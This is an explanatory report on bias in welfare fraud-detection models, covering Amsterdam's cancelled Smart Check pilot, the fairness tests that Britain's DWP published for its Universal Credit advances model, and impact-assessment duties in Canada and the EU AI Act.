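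A better model can still reduce bias by several measures at once. Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem by comparing it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. Suppose a better model caught 80% of true cases in both groups, with a false discovery rate of 10% in both. The false positive rates would be about 8% and 13%, a gap of 5 points instead of 18. The gap in false discovery rates would disappear, and the gap in the share flagged would shrink from 18 points to 11. Amsterdam's model would be less biased by all three measures, but still unequal by two of them.

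The city's own measure, the false positive share, is not part of the conflict. If the model flagged 20% of each group and 40% of those flags were mistakes, the share flagged, the false discovery rate and the false positive share would all be equal, whatever the base rates. But with unequal base rates, the false positive and false negative rates would differ between the groups. A blameless non-Dutch applicant would have a 20% chance of being flagged, compared with 15% for a blameless Dutch applicant. The formula allows such a model, though it does not show whether anyone could build one from Amsterdam's data.

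The formula also takes the base rates as given, and in Amsterdam they came from investigators' judgements. Suppose investigators were wrong about one in ten of the non-Dutch applicants they judged worth investigating, and about none of the Dutch ones. The non-Dutch group's true base rate would then be 54%, not 60%. If the model flagged the mislabelled applicants at the same rate as the others judged worth investigating, its actual false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would be 40%, the same as for Dutch applicants. A modest bias in the labels could therefore produce all of the apparent disadvantage for Dutch people on that measure. Without independent checks of the old investigations, nobody can tell how much of the difference in base rates was real.

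### Reweighting, step by step

The developers knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias. They turned to *reweighting*, a method that the computer scientists Kamiran and Calders devised. It leaves the features and labels alone and changes how much each past case counts during training. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives the standard formula:

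weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The top of the fraction is how common a combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is in the data. In an invented example of 1,000 past cases, 600 are Western, 400 are non-Western, and half of all the cases are investigation-worthy.

| Group and label | Actual cases | Expected if unrelated | Weight |
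|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worthy | 260 | 300 | 1.15 |
| Western, not worthy | 340 | 300 | 0.88 |
| Non-Western, worthy | 240 | 200 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 160 | 200 | 1.25 |

First the developer counts the cases in each row. Next she calculates the expected number, for instance 600 × 50% = 300 for the first row, and divides it by the actual number to get the weight for each case in that row. Then she retrains the model, counting each mistake on a past case at that case's weight. Missing an investigation-worthy Western applicant counts as 1.15 mistakes, while missing a non-Western one counts as 0.83. Flagging a blameless non-Western applicant counts as 1.25. In the weighted data both groups have a base rate of 50%, so features that mainly distinguish Western from non-Western people are less useful to the model.

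Amsterdam raised and lowered its weights in the same pattern. The developers needed people's nationality to set the weights, but the finished model did not use it.

On the old applications, reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. According to the Pulitzer Center article, internal tests also found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. The city wrote in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, still contains this claim and gives the model's status as "out of use".

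There were reasons for caution even then. *fairmodels* (2021), which describes software for detecting bias, points out that reweighting mainly aims at statistical parity. Amsterdam wanted equal false positive shares, which statistical parity does not guarantee. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) adds that the weights can be expected to affect a model's performance as well as how it classifies each group.

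The gap in false discovery rates also grew substantially. In the first model, flags on Dutch applicants were already wrong more often than flags on non-Dutch applicants. To even out the wrongful flags, the new model had to flag more doubtful Dutch cases and fewer doubtful non-Dutch ones, which made flags on Dutch applicants even less reliable.

The first model was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and reweighting by nationality also widened this difference. The city didn't notice because it had not included parenthood in its bias analysis.

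Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials of a similar problem. He wrote that equal averages for people with and without a migration background would not guarantee fair treatment of women with a migration background. For example, if half of non-Western applicants are women, a model that wrongly flags 4% of the men and 16% of the women in that group has an average error rate of 10%. If it also wrongly flags 10% of Western applicants, it passes the city's test by nationality. The city could test combinations of characteristics, but each additional characteristic makes the groups smaller and the results less reliable.

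### The pilot

From June to August 2023, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The city had hoped to reduce the number of investigations, but it rose. The flagged applications were hardly more likely to deserve investigation than those that caseworkers used to select.

The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often.

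Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model flagged too many applicants because its threshold was too low, and that the city could easily have raised it. This explanation is probably right, since half of the cases the model was trained on were worth investigating. The reversal is harder to explain, but the weights may have overcorrected. They offset a difference between groups in the old investigations, and if that difference was smaller among new applicants, they would have pushed the model too far the other way.

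Chance may also explain at least part of the result. If the model had wrongly flagged 55 women and 45 men, from equal numbers of applicants of each sex, women would have been wrongly flagged 22% more often. A coin tossed 100 times gives a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. The actual number of wrongful flags may have been different, but three months of applications is not much data for measuring such gaps, which is a reason not to read too much into the exact figure.

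Accounts also differ on whether staff screened applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications at the same time. If the model did replace the screening, the finding that it barely improved on staff relies on their earlier results with different applicants, which is weaker evidence than a comparison on the same applications.

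De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but in late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the city executive responsible for social affairs, told the assembly that he was stopping the pilot. He later explained that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with such a biased algorithm. The city estimated the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It could only estimate the larger sum because existing staff did most of the work.

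### What the outside audit could check

Most of these results are public because Amsterdam let journalists test its work. The city gave them the model's code and documentation, but privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists therefore wrote the tests, city officials ran them on the real data, and the city sent back only totals. Other agencies could copy this arrangement, which protects applicants' privacy while allowing some outside scrutiny.

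This evidence has weaknesses. The journalists had to trust the city not to alter the totals, though they saw no sign that it had. More seriously, the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. It could not recreate the split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding can explain, although the overall findings were the same.

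The totals also covered one characteristic at a time, such as gender, citizenship or parenthood, so they cannot show how the model treated women with a non-Western nationality. De Zwart's warning about combinations of characteristics therefore remains untested.

### Did the method fail, or did the test succeed?

De Zwart concludes from the project that some uses of AI are a bad idea however carefully a city carries them out. Amsterdam had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend, including bias tests, a human rights assessment and measures against automation bias, and still produced a biased model. But one model is weak evidence that fair profiling is impossible, and this one had at least two faults that a second attempt might have fixed: an unsuitable threshold and training data from cases that staff had already selected. The city could have trained the next version on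 randomly selected applications.

De Zwart has a better argument, which doesn't depend on the pilot. He doubts that a government may legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, when it fundamentally cannot predict this. The Participation Council raised the same kind of objection. Both are about whether the city should score every applicant, so even a perfectly unbiased pilot would not have answered them.

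Amsterdam set out what would count as failure, looked for it, found it within months and stopped. This is a great improvement on a national tax authority that went six years without really examining whom its model selected. But the model had passed the bias test on old applications, and only the live pilot revealed the problem. An agency that stopped testing after the first successful result, as many presumably would, would have put Smart Check into regular use. Some of the people wrongly flagged in the live pilot may also have faced investigations they would otherwise have avoided.

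Two researchers think that both sides expect too much of the measures. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that fairness measures are at best diagnostics. An agency can use them to spot decisions that may be discriminatory, but developers should not treat them as constraints on a model, because fairness belongs to the whole system of rules, staff and appeals in which the model works. Hilde Weerts reached a similar conclusion in a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. She explains in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that a measure can show how large a difference is but not whether there is a good reason for it, and that developers can equalise a number in many ways that do not serve the purpose of equalising it.

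Amsterdam could equalise wrongful flags between migrants and Dutch people by wrongly flagging either fewer migrants or more Dutch people, and its chosen measure would improve just as much either way. The number of investigations rose in the pilot, so too much of the equality seems to have come from wrongly flagging more Dutch people.

Weerts still believes that a fair system should be possible in some cases, but she questions whether it is worth the cost of building it, running it and paying the experts it needs. She suggests that preventing fraud may be a better use of the money. IJmker and a colleague wondered whether Amsterdam should have hired more people to talk to residents instead. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. The bias tests could not have answered these questions because they only compared one way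 of selecting suspects with another.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that when the city cancelled the model, it went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits such systems, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials. One reason is that a single model would have screened every applicant in the same way, while caseworkers differ and can be persuaded. But that does not excuse leaving a known bias in place. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated and said her group had always said so. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

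## Britain's published fairness tests for benefit advances

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tested a fraud model that it had already used for about three years and found large differences between groups. It published these findings in July 2025 and kept the model, whereas Amsterdam cancelled its welfare model when a live pilot showed bias. The DWP also chose the measures, did the analysis and decided what the results meant, even though publication is meant to let outsiders see how a system treats people and press the agency to fix it.

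### How the advances model works

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants wait several weeks for their first payment. In the meantime they can ask for an advance, which they later repay. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion.

Fraudsters exploited the scheme soon after DWP began accepting requests online. In 2020 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims over 18 months. DWP responded with tighter identity checks and other controls. These have included a machine learning model since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

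DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official description of the tool, calls it a supervised binary classifier. It learned from past requests labelled by their outcomes, and it estimates from the details of a new claim the probability that the request is fraudulent. If the risk is high, an employee reviews the request before any payment and approves or refuses it.

DWP also sends employees some randomly chosen requests that the model rated low-risk. The employees don't see a score and don't know whether the model flagged a request. This is a better design than Allegheny County's, where screeners see the score. DWP also finds some of the fraud the model misses through the random cases, which helps counter a feedback loop.

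However, hiding the flag from employees means they can't tell a claimant that a model picked out her request. She can appeal against a refusal in the normal way or request another advance, but she may never learn that the model played a part.

### How the figures became public

DWP published its analysis only after years of pressure. The Public Accounts Committee, MPs who examine government spending, concluded that the department had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had given the committee evidence and complained that DWP was "systematically opaque" when asked for information. DWP then promised to publish its fairness analyses in its 2023–24 accounts.

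The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) did not publish the full analysis for that year. At the hearing recorded in the Public Accounts Committee's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025), officials said they had shown it to committee members privately because they thought publishing it would reveal too much to fraudsters. Campaigners also obtained internal documents. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* describes analyses that found disparities in the advances model and several pilot tools, and reports that DWP went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

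DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment for the year to March 2025, contained the first detailed public figures. Peter Schofield, the department's most senior official, told MPs that staff had written this one for publication. Its tables contain no information about the model's features, so DWP could probably have released similar tables a year earlier.

### What the department measured

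DWP compared groups on two measures. *Risking* is the share of a group's requests that the model flags, and *outcome* is the share of those flagged requests that staff then refuse. DWP treats a refusal as proof that the flag was correct, so the outcome measure equals one minus the false discovery rate. If staff refuse 30% of flagged requests, the false discovery rate is 70%.

For each measure, DWP divided a group's rate by that of the largest comparable group:

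relative likelihood = group's rate / comparison group's rate

If the model flagged 3% of one group and 2% of the comparison group, the relative likelihood would be 1.5. DWP calls a difference "notable" if this ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25. This range is useful because, with so many requests, even trivial differences can be statistically significant.

| Group (comparison group) | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag led to refusal | DWP's reading |
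|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 (35–44) | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Aged 25–34 (35–44) | 1.13 | 1.22 | Consistent |
| Aged 45–54 (35–44) | 1.35 | 0.86 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 55–65 (35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 66 and over (35–44) | 49.24 | 0.23 | Inconsistent |
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |
| Couples (single claimants) | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
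| Reported an illness (did not) | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

Every difference is statistically significant except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals. People aged 66 and over made only 0.1% of the requests, so their figure of 49.24 is less alarming than it looks. They can normally get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or when they move from an older benefit.

DWP published only ratios, not the underlying rates. The model flagged requests from the oldest group at 49.24 times the rate for people aged 35 to 44. It can't flag more than 100% of any group, so it flagged at most about 2% of requests from people aged 35 to 44 (100 divided by 49.24). Flags are therefore rare for most claimants.

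### A rule that ignores size

DWP considers a result good when both ratios point in the same direction, so that if the model flags a group more often, staff also refuse a larger share of that group's flagged requests. The reasoning is that the model should flag a group more often only if there is more fraud to find in it.

DWP judged the result for couples "good" because both ratios were below 1, but the result shows a flaw in this rule. Suppose the model flags 20 of every 1,000 single claimants and staff refuse 4 of them, leaving 16 who did nothing wrong. With DWP's ratios, the model would flag about 17 of every 1,000 couples and staff would refuse about 1, also leaving 16. The model would therefore flag honest couples about as often as honest single people, while finding only a fifth as much fraud among couples.

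The outcome measure also doesn't show how common fraud is in a group. A group with very little fraud could have a high refusal rate if the model flagged only its most blatant cases. DWP already checks some requests at random, and could give a better indication of fraud by publishing how often staff refuse those requests in each group. For small groups, this might require several years of data.

### Foreign and older claimants

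The model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and staff then refused almost the same share of flagged applicants in each group. As with the American tool COMPAS, flags were about equally reliable for both groups, but an honest foreign applicant was more than twice as likely to be flagged as an honest UK applicant. To its credit, DWP listed nationality among the disparities that needed action, though it could have pointed only to the equal reliability and declared the result fair.

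The figures for people aged 55 to 65 are harder to defend because the model treated this group worse on both measures. It flagged them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those flags were less reliable, leading to refusal only 0.58 times as often.

Neil Couling, the director general responsible for fraud, told the MPs that the problem arose because pensioners can't usually claim Universal Credit, so the model flags their requests as suspicious even when a younger partner makes them eligible. The MP Sarah Olney pointed out that the problem started at age 45. Couling answered that pensioners can have much younger partners.

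This probably explains the oldest group but not much else. If mixed-age couples caused the excess among people in their forties and fifties, one might expect the model to flag couples more often than single people, but it flagged them less often. The published tables don't combine age with relationship status, so they can't show whether mixed-age couples caused the excess.

On nationality, Couling said that people from other countries try to get advances they have no right to, and that the model also flags foreign nationals who live in Britain and qualify. He expected retraining to reduce the excess in both cases. He added that DWP has its own reason to reduce it, because checking honest requests "burns money".

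### What the tests could not detect

Britain's Equality Act protects nine characteristics, including age, disability, race and sex, but DWP could test the model for fairness only by age. It asks claimants about some of the others, but the questions are optional, and DWP uses the answers only if at least 70% of the relevant group has responded. Too few of the people the model flagged had responded.

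The 70% rule leaves most of the law's protected groups without any test, though it is reasonable because people who answer may differ from those who don't. Amnesty International told the committee that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). DWP could instead survey a random sample of flagged and unflagged claimants and follow up those who don't reply. Fraudsters would presumably ignore the survey, but the most important people to count in a fairness test are the honest claimants whom the model wrongly flagged.

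DWP also states, misleadingly, that nationality is not a protected characteristic. Section 9 of the Equality Act includes nationality in its definition of race, so the 2.27 figure is directly relevant to equality law, although DWP presents it as extra information about the model's behaviour.

The outcome measure is also weak because an employee's refusal does not prove fraud, just as a stopped payment did not prove an error in the Dutch childcare scandal. Suppose 20 of 100 flagged British applicants are fraudsters, compared with 14 of 100 flagged foreign applicants. If staff refuse all of these fraudsters and also six honest foreign applicants whose papers are hard to verify, the refusal rate is 20% in both groups and the model looks equally accurate for both.

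Hiding the score doesn't prevent this, because the employee still reviews the claimant's details. The model may then learn from the mistaken refusals. DWP could check for this by having a second employee independently review a random sample of refusals, and could publish how often the two employees disagreed for each group.

### "Three times more effective"

DWP's main argument for the model is that it is about three times as effective as random selection. DWP calculated the precise figure, 2.9, by dividing the refusal rate among flagged requests by the rate in a sample that combined flagged and unflagged requests "in equal proportions".

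That phrase must mean that DWP sampled the same fraction of flagged and unflagged requests. If half the sample had come from each group, the result could not have exceeded 2. For instance, if staff refused 30% of flagged requests, they would refuse at least 15% of the mixed sample, even if they refused none of the unflagged requests. Equal fractions make the sample representative, so on that reading 2.9 is a fair measure of how much better the model is than chance.

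DWP's published figures don't show how many flags are wrong. If staff refuse 2% of randomly selected requests, they refuse about 6% of flagged ones, so 94 of every 100 people flagged are honest. If they refuse 20% of randomly selected requests, 42 of every 100 people flagged are honest. DWP hasn't published the refusal rate for either group.

DWP estimates that fraud and error on advances cost between zero and £60 million in 2024–25, at most 7.5% of the money paid. If 7.5% of requests were also fraudulent, about 78% of the people flagged would be honest. This figure is rough because DWP's estimate covers only money it paid out. It leaves out attempts that its checks stopped, so the true share of fraudulent requests could be higher.

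DWP also argues that a wrong flag does little harm. The department normally pays unflagged requests the same day. For claimants whom the model flagged and staff later approved, the median delay was one day, the same as for other fraud checks. Before DWP introduced the model and other data-driven checks, every claimant had to attend an appointment in person to get an advance, so most people probably get their money sooner now.

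A median can hide long delays, though. If 60 of 100 people wait one day and 40 wait two weeks, the median is one day, but those 40 may have no money for food while they wait for an advance. The figure also leaves out honest people whom staff refused. When Olney asked whether flagged claimants had to supply more evidence, Schofield replied that it depended on the situation.

The model's benefits are small as well. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to the MPs, Schofield (2025) put its direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. That is roughly 2,300 refusals a year, compared with 1.4 million advances paid. Trendall asked DWP whether the model had saved more than it cost but did not get a clear answer.

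The fairness assessment says the model "contributed to" more than halving advances fraud. That may be literally true, but Schofield's letter attributes a much larger amount of prevented fraud to the department's controls as a whole. DWP also does not measure advances fraud directly with random checks, so it infers the total from its wider fraud statistics. The case for keeping the model is therefore reasonable only if a wrong flag does people very little harm.

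### Why the department kept it

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination or unfair treatment. It kept the model and promised to retrain it, then repeat the analysis to see whether the disparities had shrunk.

DWP based its decision to keep using the model mostly on the safeguards, the short delay and the model's effectiveness. These reasons would have been just as strong if the model had flagged foreigners four times as often. DWP's method defines when a disparity is notable, but not when it is bad enough to suspend the model. An outside assessor might have made the same decision, but would have had less reason to choose a standard that the model could hardly fail.

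Publication still allowed MPs to ask Couling about particular age groups. It also lets outsiders compare his answers with the tables and see that DWP counted the result for couples as a success.

At the same hearing, Couling said he had renamed the fairness assessment an "effectiveness" assessment because fraudsters hide among people with protected characteristics. For example, someone might falsely claim to be disabled to get more money, and a model that caught such people would appear to target disabled claimants.

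Fraudsters can imitate disabled people, but the published figures don't show that happening here. The model flagged people who reported an illness much less often than it flagged others, though reporting an illness is not the same as being disabled in law. If fraudsters did imitate disabled people, honest disabled claimants would still face more checks as a result. An assessment that measures only how efficiently the model finds fraud could overlook that burden.

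### Transparency records with missing fields

Britain has a second route to openness, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form on which public bodies describe an algorithmic tool's purpose, data, human oversight and risks. The government introduced it in 2021 and made it mandatory for departments in 2024, though by guidance rather than law. According to Trendall, the public collection had 125 records in April 2026, all but nine published since the start of 2025. Twelve of the records came from DWP.

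DWP published the record for the advances model in December 2025. The record describes the type of model and the human review, but DWP withheld 17 fields, including how many requests the model handles, what data it was trained on and how complete those data are. DWP cites an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act for material whose release could hamper crime prevention.

The exemption makes sense for the features, because a fraudster who knew them could adjust a request to avoid a flag. It is much less convincing for the number of people flagged, because a fraudster would learn almost nothing from it and the public could use it to work out how many honest claimants the model affects.

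People who think a public body has misused the exemption when answering an information request can complain and have the decision reviewed. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that there is no equivalent route for the transparency records, so departments risk "marking their own homework". A regulator with access to the full record could check the withheld fields without publishing them.

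### What changed in 2026

On 10 July 2026 Schofield's office sent the committee the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), about the model's effectiveness assessment, which Parliament published on 3 September. The latest known figures by age and nationality still cover the year to March 2025, so it is unclear whether retraining has reduced the gaps.

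The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens who settled in Britain before Brexit took effect, also looked into the model. In August, the IMA announced in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it would take no further action. Its staff had visited DWP and were assured by classified information they saw there that "nationality, or similar" was not a risk factor in the model. This is valuable evidence because an outside body saw material that DWP keeps from the public.

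But removing nationality from the features does not ensure equal treatment, as the Dutch student profile showed. The IMA concluded that the EU citizens it protects face no increased risk of disadvantage from the model. That is hard to reconcile with a flag rate 2.27 times as high for non-UK nationals, unless EU citizens differ from other non-UK nationals or retraining has solved the problem. The IMA relied partly on DWP's 2025 assessment and published no figures of its own.

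In October the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, and at what rates by protected characteristic. DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". This may be literally correct, since the advances model sends requests to staff who decide on payment, but the reply gave no rates for any group.

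The same reply listed Targeted Case Reviews among DWP's measures against fraud and error, without mentioning AI. In these reviews, staff re-examine existing Universal Credit claims. Four weeks after the reply, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a model to choose which claims to review. DWP said that staff would make all the decisions, while researchers warned that some claimants could be at a disadvantage.

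This could affect far more people than the advances model does. Schofield told MPs in December 2025 that DWP had reviewed about 900,000 claims in a year. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) found that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect. At that rate, about 720,000 of 900,000 reviews would find nothing wrong. A model that doubled the success rate could find as many incorrect claims with half the reviews, which would spare many honest people a review.

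It could also direct more of the remaining reviews at foreigners or older people, as the advances model did with its flags. DWP could not then cite the one-day delay in its defence, because a review can require a claimant to produce documents about a benefit she already lives on. One man told Big Brother Watch that officials' demands for evidence had put him under serious "psychological strain", and that DWP had barely explained why it wanted the evidence.

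## Duties before use in Canada and the European Union

Britain's benefits department had been using its advances model for about three years when it published detailed fairness figures. Canada and the European Union (EU), by contrast, want public bodies to look for harm before a system affects anyone. Both rely on an *impact assessment*, a structured written examination of whom a system could harm. Canadian federal departments have had to complete one since April 2020. The EU's duties for benefit systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, so only Canada's approach can be judged in practice so far.

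### Which Canadian systems count

Canada's rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a policy that binds federal departments but is not an act of parliament. If a department breaks the directive, the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, decides the consequences.

The directive covers systems that make or support an *administrative decision*, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It applies even when an official makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as estimating the probability of fraud, giving a client a score, and summarising a client's information for an officer who decides on eligibility. A federal department that used a language model as English councils do would probably need an assessment, even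 though the model doesn't score people.

Even simple software built from hand-written rules counts if it replaces or assists an official's judgement, but a program that only applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, does not.

The bigger gaps are in what the directive covers. It applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to provinces and cities, which run most of Canada's welfare, child protection and social housing. It also excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the federal child benefit, so it would not cover a model like the one in the Dutch childcare scandal if that agency built one. Systems from before April 2020 are also exempt until a department significantly modifies them.

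### From 65 questions to a level

A department completes the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publishes the final version. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Of those points, 52 are for the impact on people and the environment, 55 for the data, and 62 for the project, the technology and the type of decision. Another 41 questions cover safeguards and are worth up to 75 points. A department that gets at least 80% of the safeguard points can deduct 15% from its risk score.

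The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. Level I goes up to 25%, Level II to 50%, Level III to 75% and Level IV to 100%.

The table shows the requirements in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft it consulted on before amending the directive in June 2025. Details of the adopted wording may differ.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
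|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias testing before launch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Analysis of effects on different groups | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to clients | Yes | Yes | Yes, pointing to an explanation of the system | Yes, pointing to an explanation of the system |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone, staff can override it | System may decide alone, staff can override it | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
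| Approval | Senior official in charge of the programme | Senior official in charge of the programme | Head of department | Treasury Board |

The draft keeps the 2023 version's number of peer reviewers and its rule on who makes the final decision, but no longer lets a department publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. It adds notice at Level I and a duty to record complaints and human overrides and use them to correct problems. Allegheny County's experience suggests that these records would be useful, because a single screener can't see a pattern across thousands of overrides.

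Bias testing applies at every level, which is a strength, but neither the 2023 version nor the draft specifies a fairness measure or how large a difference is acceptable. A department could choose the measure on which its model looks best, or find a large difference and decide that it is acceptable, as a British department did.

The scoring can also understate risk. A system could get the maximum for its impact and for the type of decision, 60 points in all, and still be in Level II if its other answers added little, since 60 of 169 is 36%. And a department that doesn't know the answer to a question has to select the option with the lowest score, so a team that has never checked how its model affects disabled people may get a lower risk score than one that checked and found a problem. Giving unknown answers the highest score would be safer and would reward teams for finding out.

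Two published assessments of models for Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit, show that a model's impact level can depend heavily on the form used. Both models help staff decide which claims to recalculate. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the model intended to reduce a backlog give it 27 points and put it in Level II. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the other model give it 30 points but put it only in Level I, which at the time required neither peer review nor notice to claimants. The most likely explanation is that the department used two versions of the form with different maximum scores. On the current form, 27 points would be 16% of the maximum, well within Level I.

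### What departments have published

Canadian departments do complete assessments. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) lists the employment and transport agencies, the veterans' department and the federal police among those that have. The Government of Canada's open data portal shows that the immigration department added one in November 2025 for a model that helps process applications to extend study permits.

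It is much harder to tell how many assessments are missing. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses the whole of the first federal AI register, which the government released in November 2025. The register lists 409 systems, about 160 (39%) of them in production. Most would not need an assessment, since 86% of all the systems serve internal efficiency and only 21.4% use personal information. But the register fields the paper describes, such as a system's purpose, developer and data sources, do not show whether the directive applies or whether an assessment exists. Dividing the number of published assessments by 160 would therefore not give a meaningful compliance rate.

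The register is probably incomplete as well. It covers 42 organisations, while the government has more than 200 departments and agencies. Some of the others may not use AI, but according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials compiled this first version from existing documents, including published assessments and answers to members of parliament. A department that had never assessed or disclosed a system could easily be missing from both the register and the published assessments.

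The Government of Canada's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* records that people consulted during an earlier review asked for open data on whether departments comply. The 2024 draft proposed that the Treasury Board's staff monitor departments and publish a yearly summary. A proper audit would start with every system in production, identify those that make or support decisions about people, and look for an assessment of each. Adding one column to the register would let outsiders do much of this work.

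### When a benefit system is high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act is a law that applies to national and local authorities as well as companies. Its heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, most of which it identifies by their use. Annex III lists these uses, and it includes AI that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

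A model that ranked welfare applicants by how likely they were to qualify would clearly be on the list. It is less clear whether a model that only selected claims for checking would be, because an agency could argue that its staff, not the model, evaluate eligibility. That argument seems weak for systems such as the Dutch childcare model, where a flag could lead to the state reclaiming a benefit, but a court may have to settle the question.

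The Act also exempts listed systems that do not pose a significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as someone's economic situation, reliability or behaviour, so a risk score for a claimant normally counts as profiling.

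The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, days before the original deadline. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the delay for high-risk systems first among the changes that companies and public bodies should note. The delay is 16 months for the uses in Annex III, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, public authorities have until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply, unless the design changes significantly before then. An agency that launches a model in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before these duties apply.

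### What the EU will require

Article 27 of the Act requires public bodies to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use almost any system on the Annex III list. The assessment has to contain:

1. a description of the process in which the body will use the system;
2. how long and how often it will use it;
3. the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected;
4. the specific risks of harm to them;
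5. how people will oversee the system;
6. what the body will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The body then sends the results to the national authority that supervises AI products, but does not have to wait for approval. It can reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the company that made the system, which saves work but could carry over a mistake.

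Other duties fall on the *provider*, which is whoever develops the system or has it developed under its own name. An agency that builds its own model is also its provider. Under Article 10, the provider must examine the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, pay particular attention to feedback loops, and identify gaps in the data. If this duty had applied to the Dutch benefits department, the department would have had to examine whether reviewers had labelled flagged applications correctly.

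The provider also has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the result. The agency using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. However, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a discriminatory system's advice as often as a fair system's, even though they had the authority to reject it.

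A public authority must also register its use of the system in an EU database, with a summary of its rights assessment. For benefit systems, this part of the database is public. The authority must tell people that a high-risk system is used to help make decisions about them.

Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation from the agency of such a system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a decision based on the system has legal or similarly serious effects that they believe harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the EU's Court of Justice strengthened a related right under the General Data Protection Regulation in February 2025, ruling that a complex description of an algorithm is not a comprehensible explanation.

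Under Canada's draft, from Level II upwards, a department that refuses a client a benefit automatically gives her an explanation, including the main factors behind the system's output and how officers used it. In the EU, she has to know that she can ask for an explanation, and then request it. Neither right helps much against unequal treatment, though. For example, a foreign claimant might learn that a recent change of address raised her score, but not that the model flags foreigners twice as often as citizens.

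### Using sensitive data to look for bias

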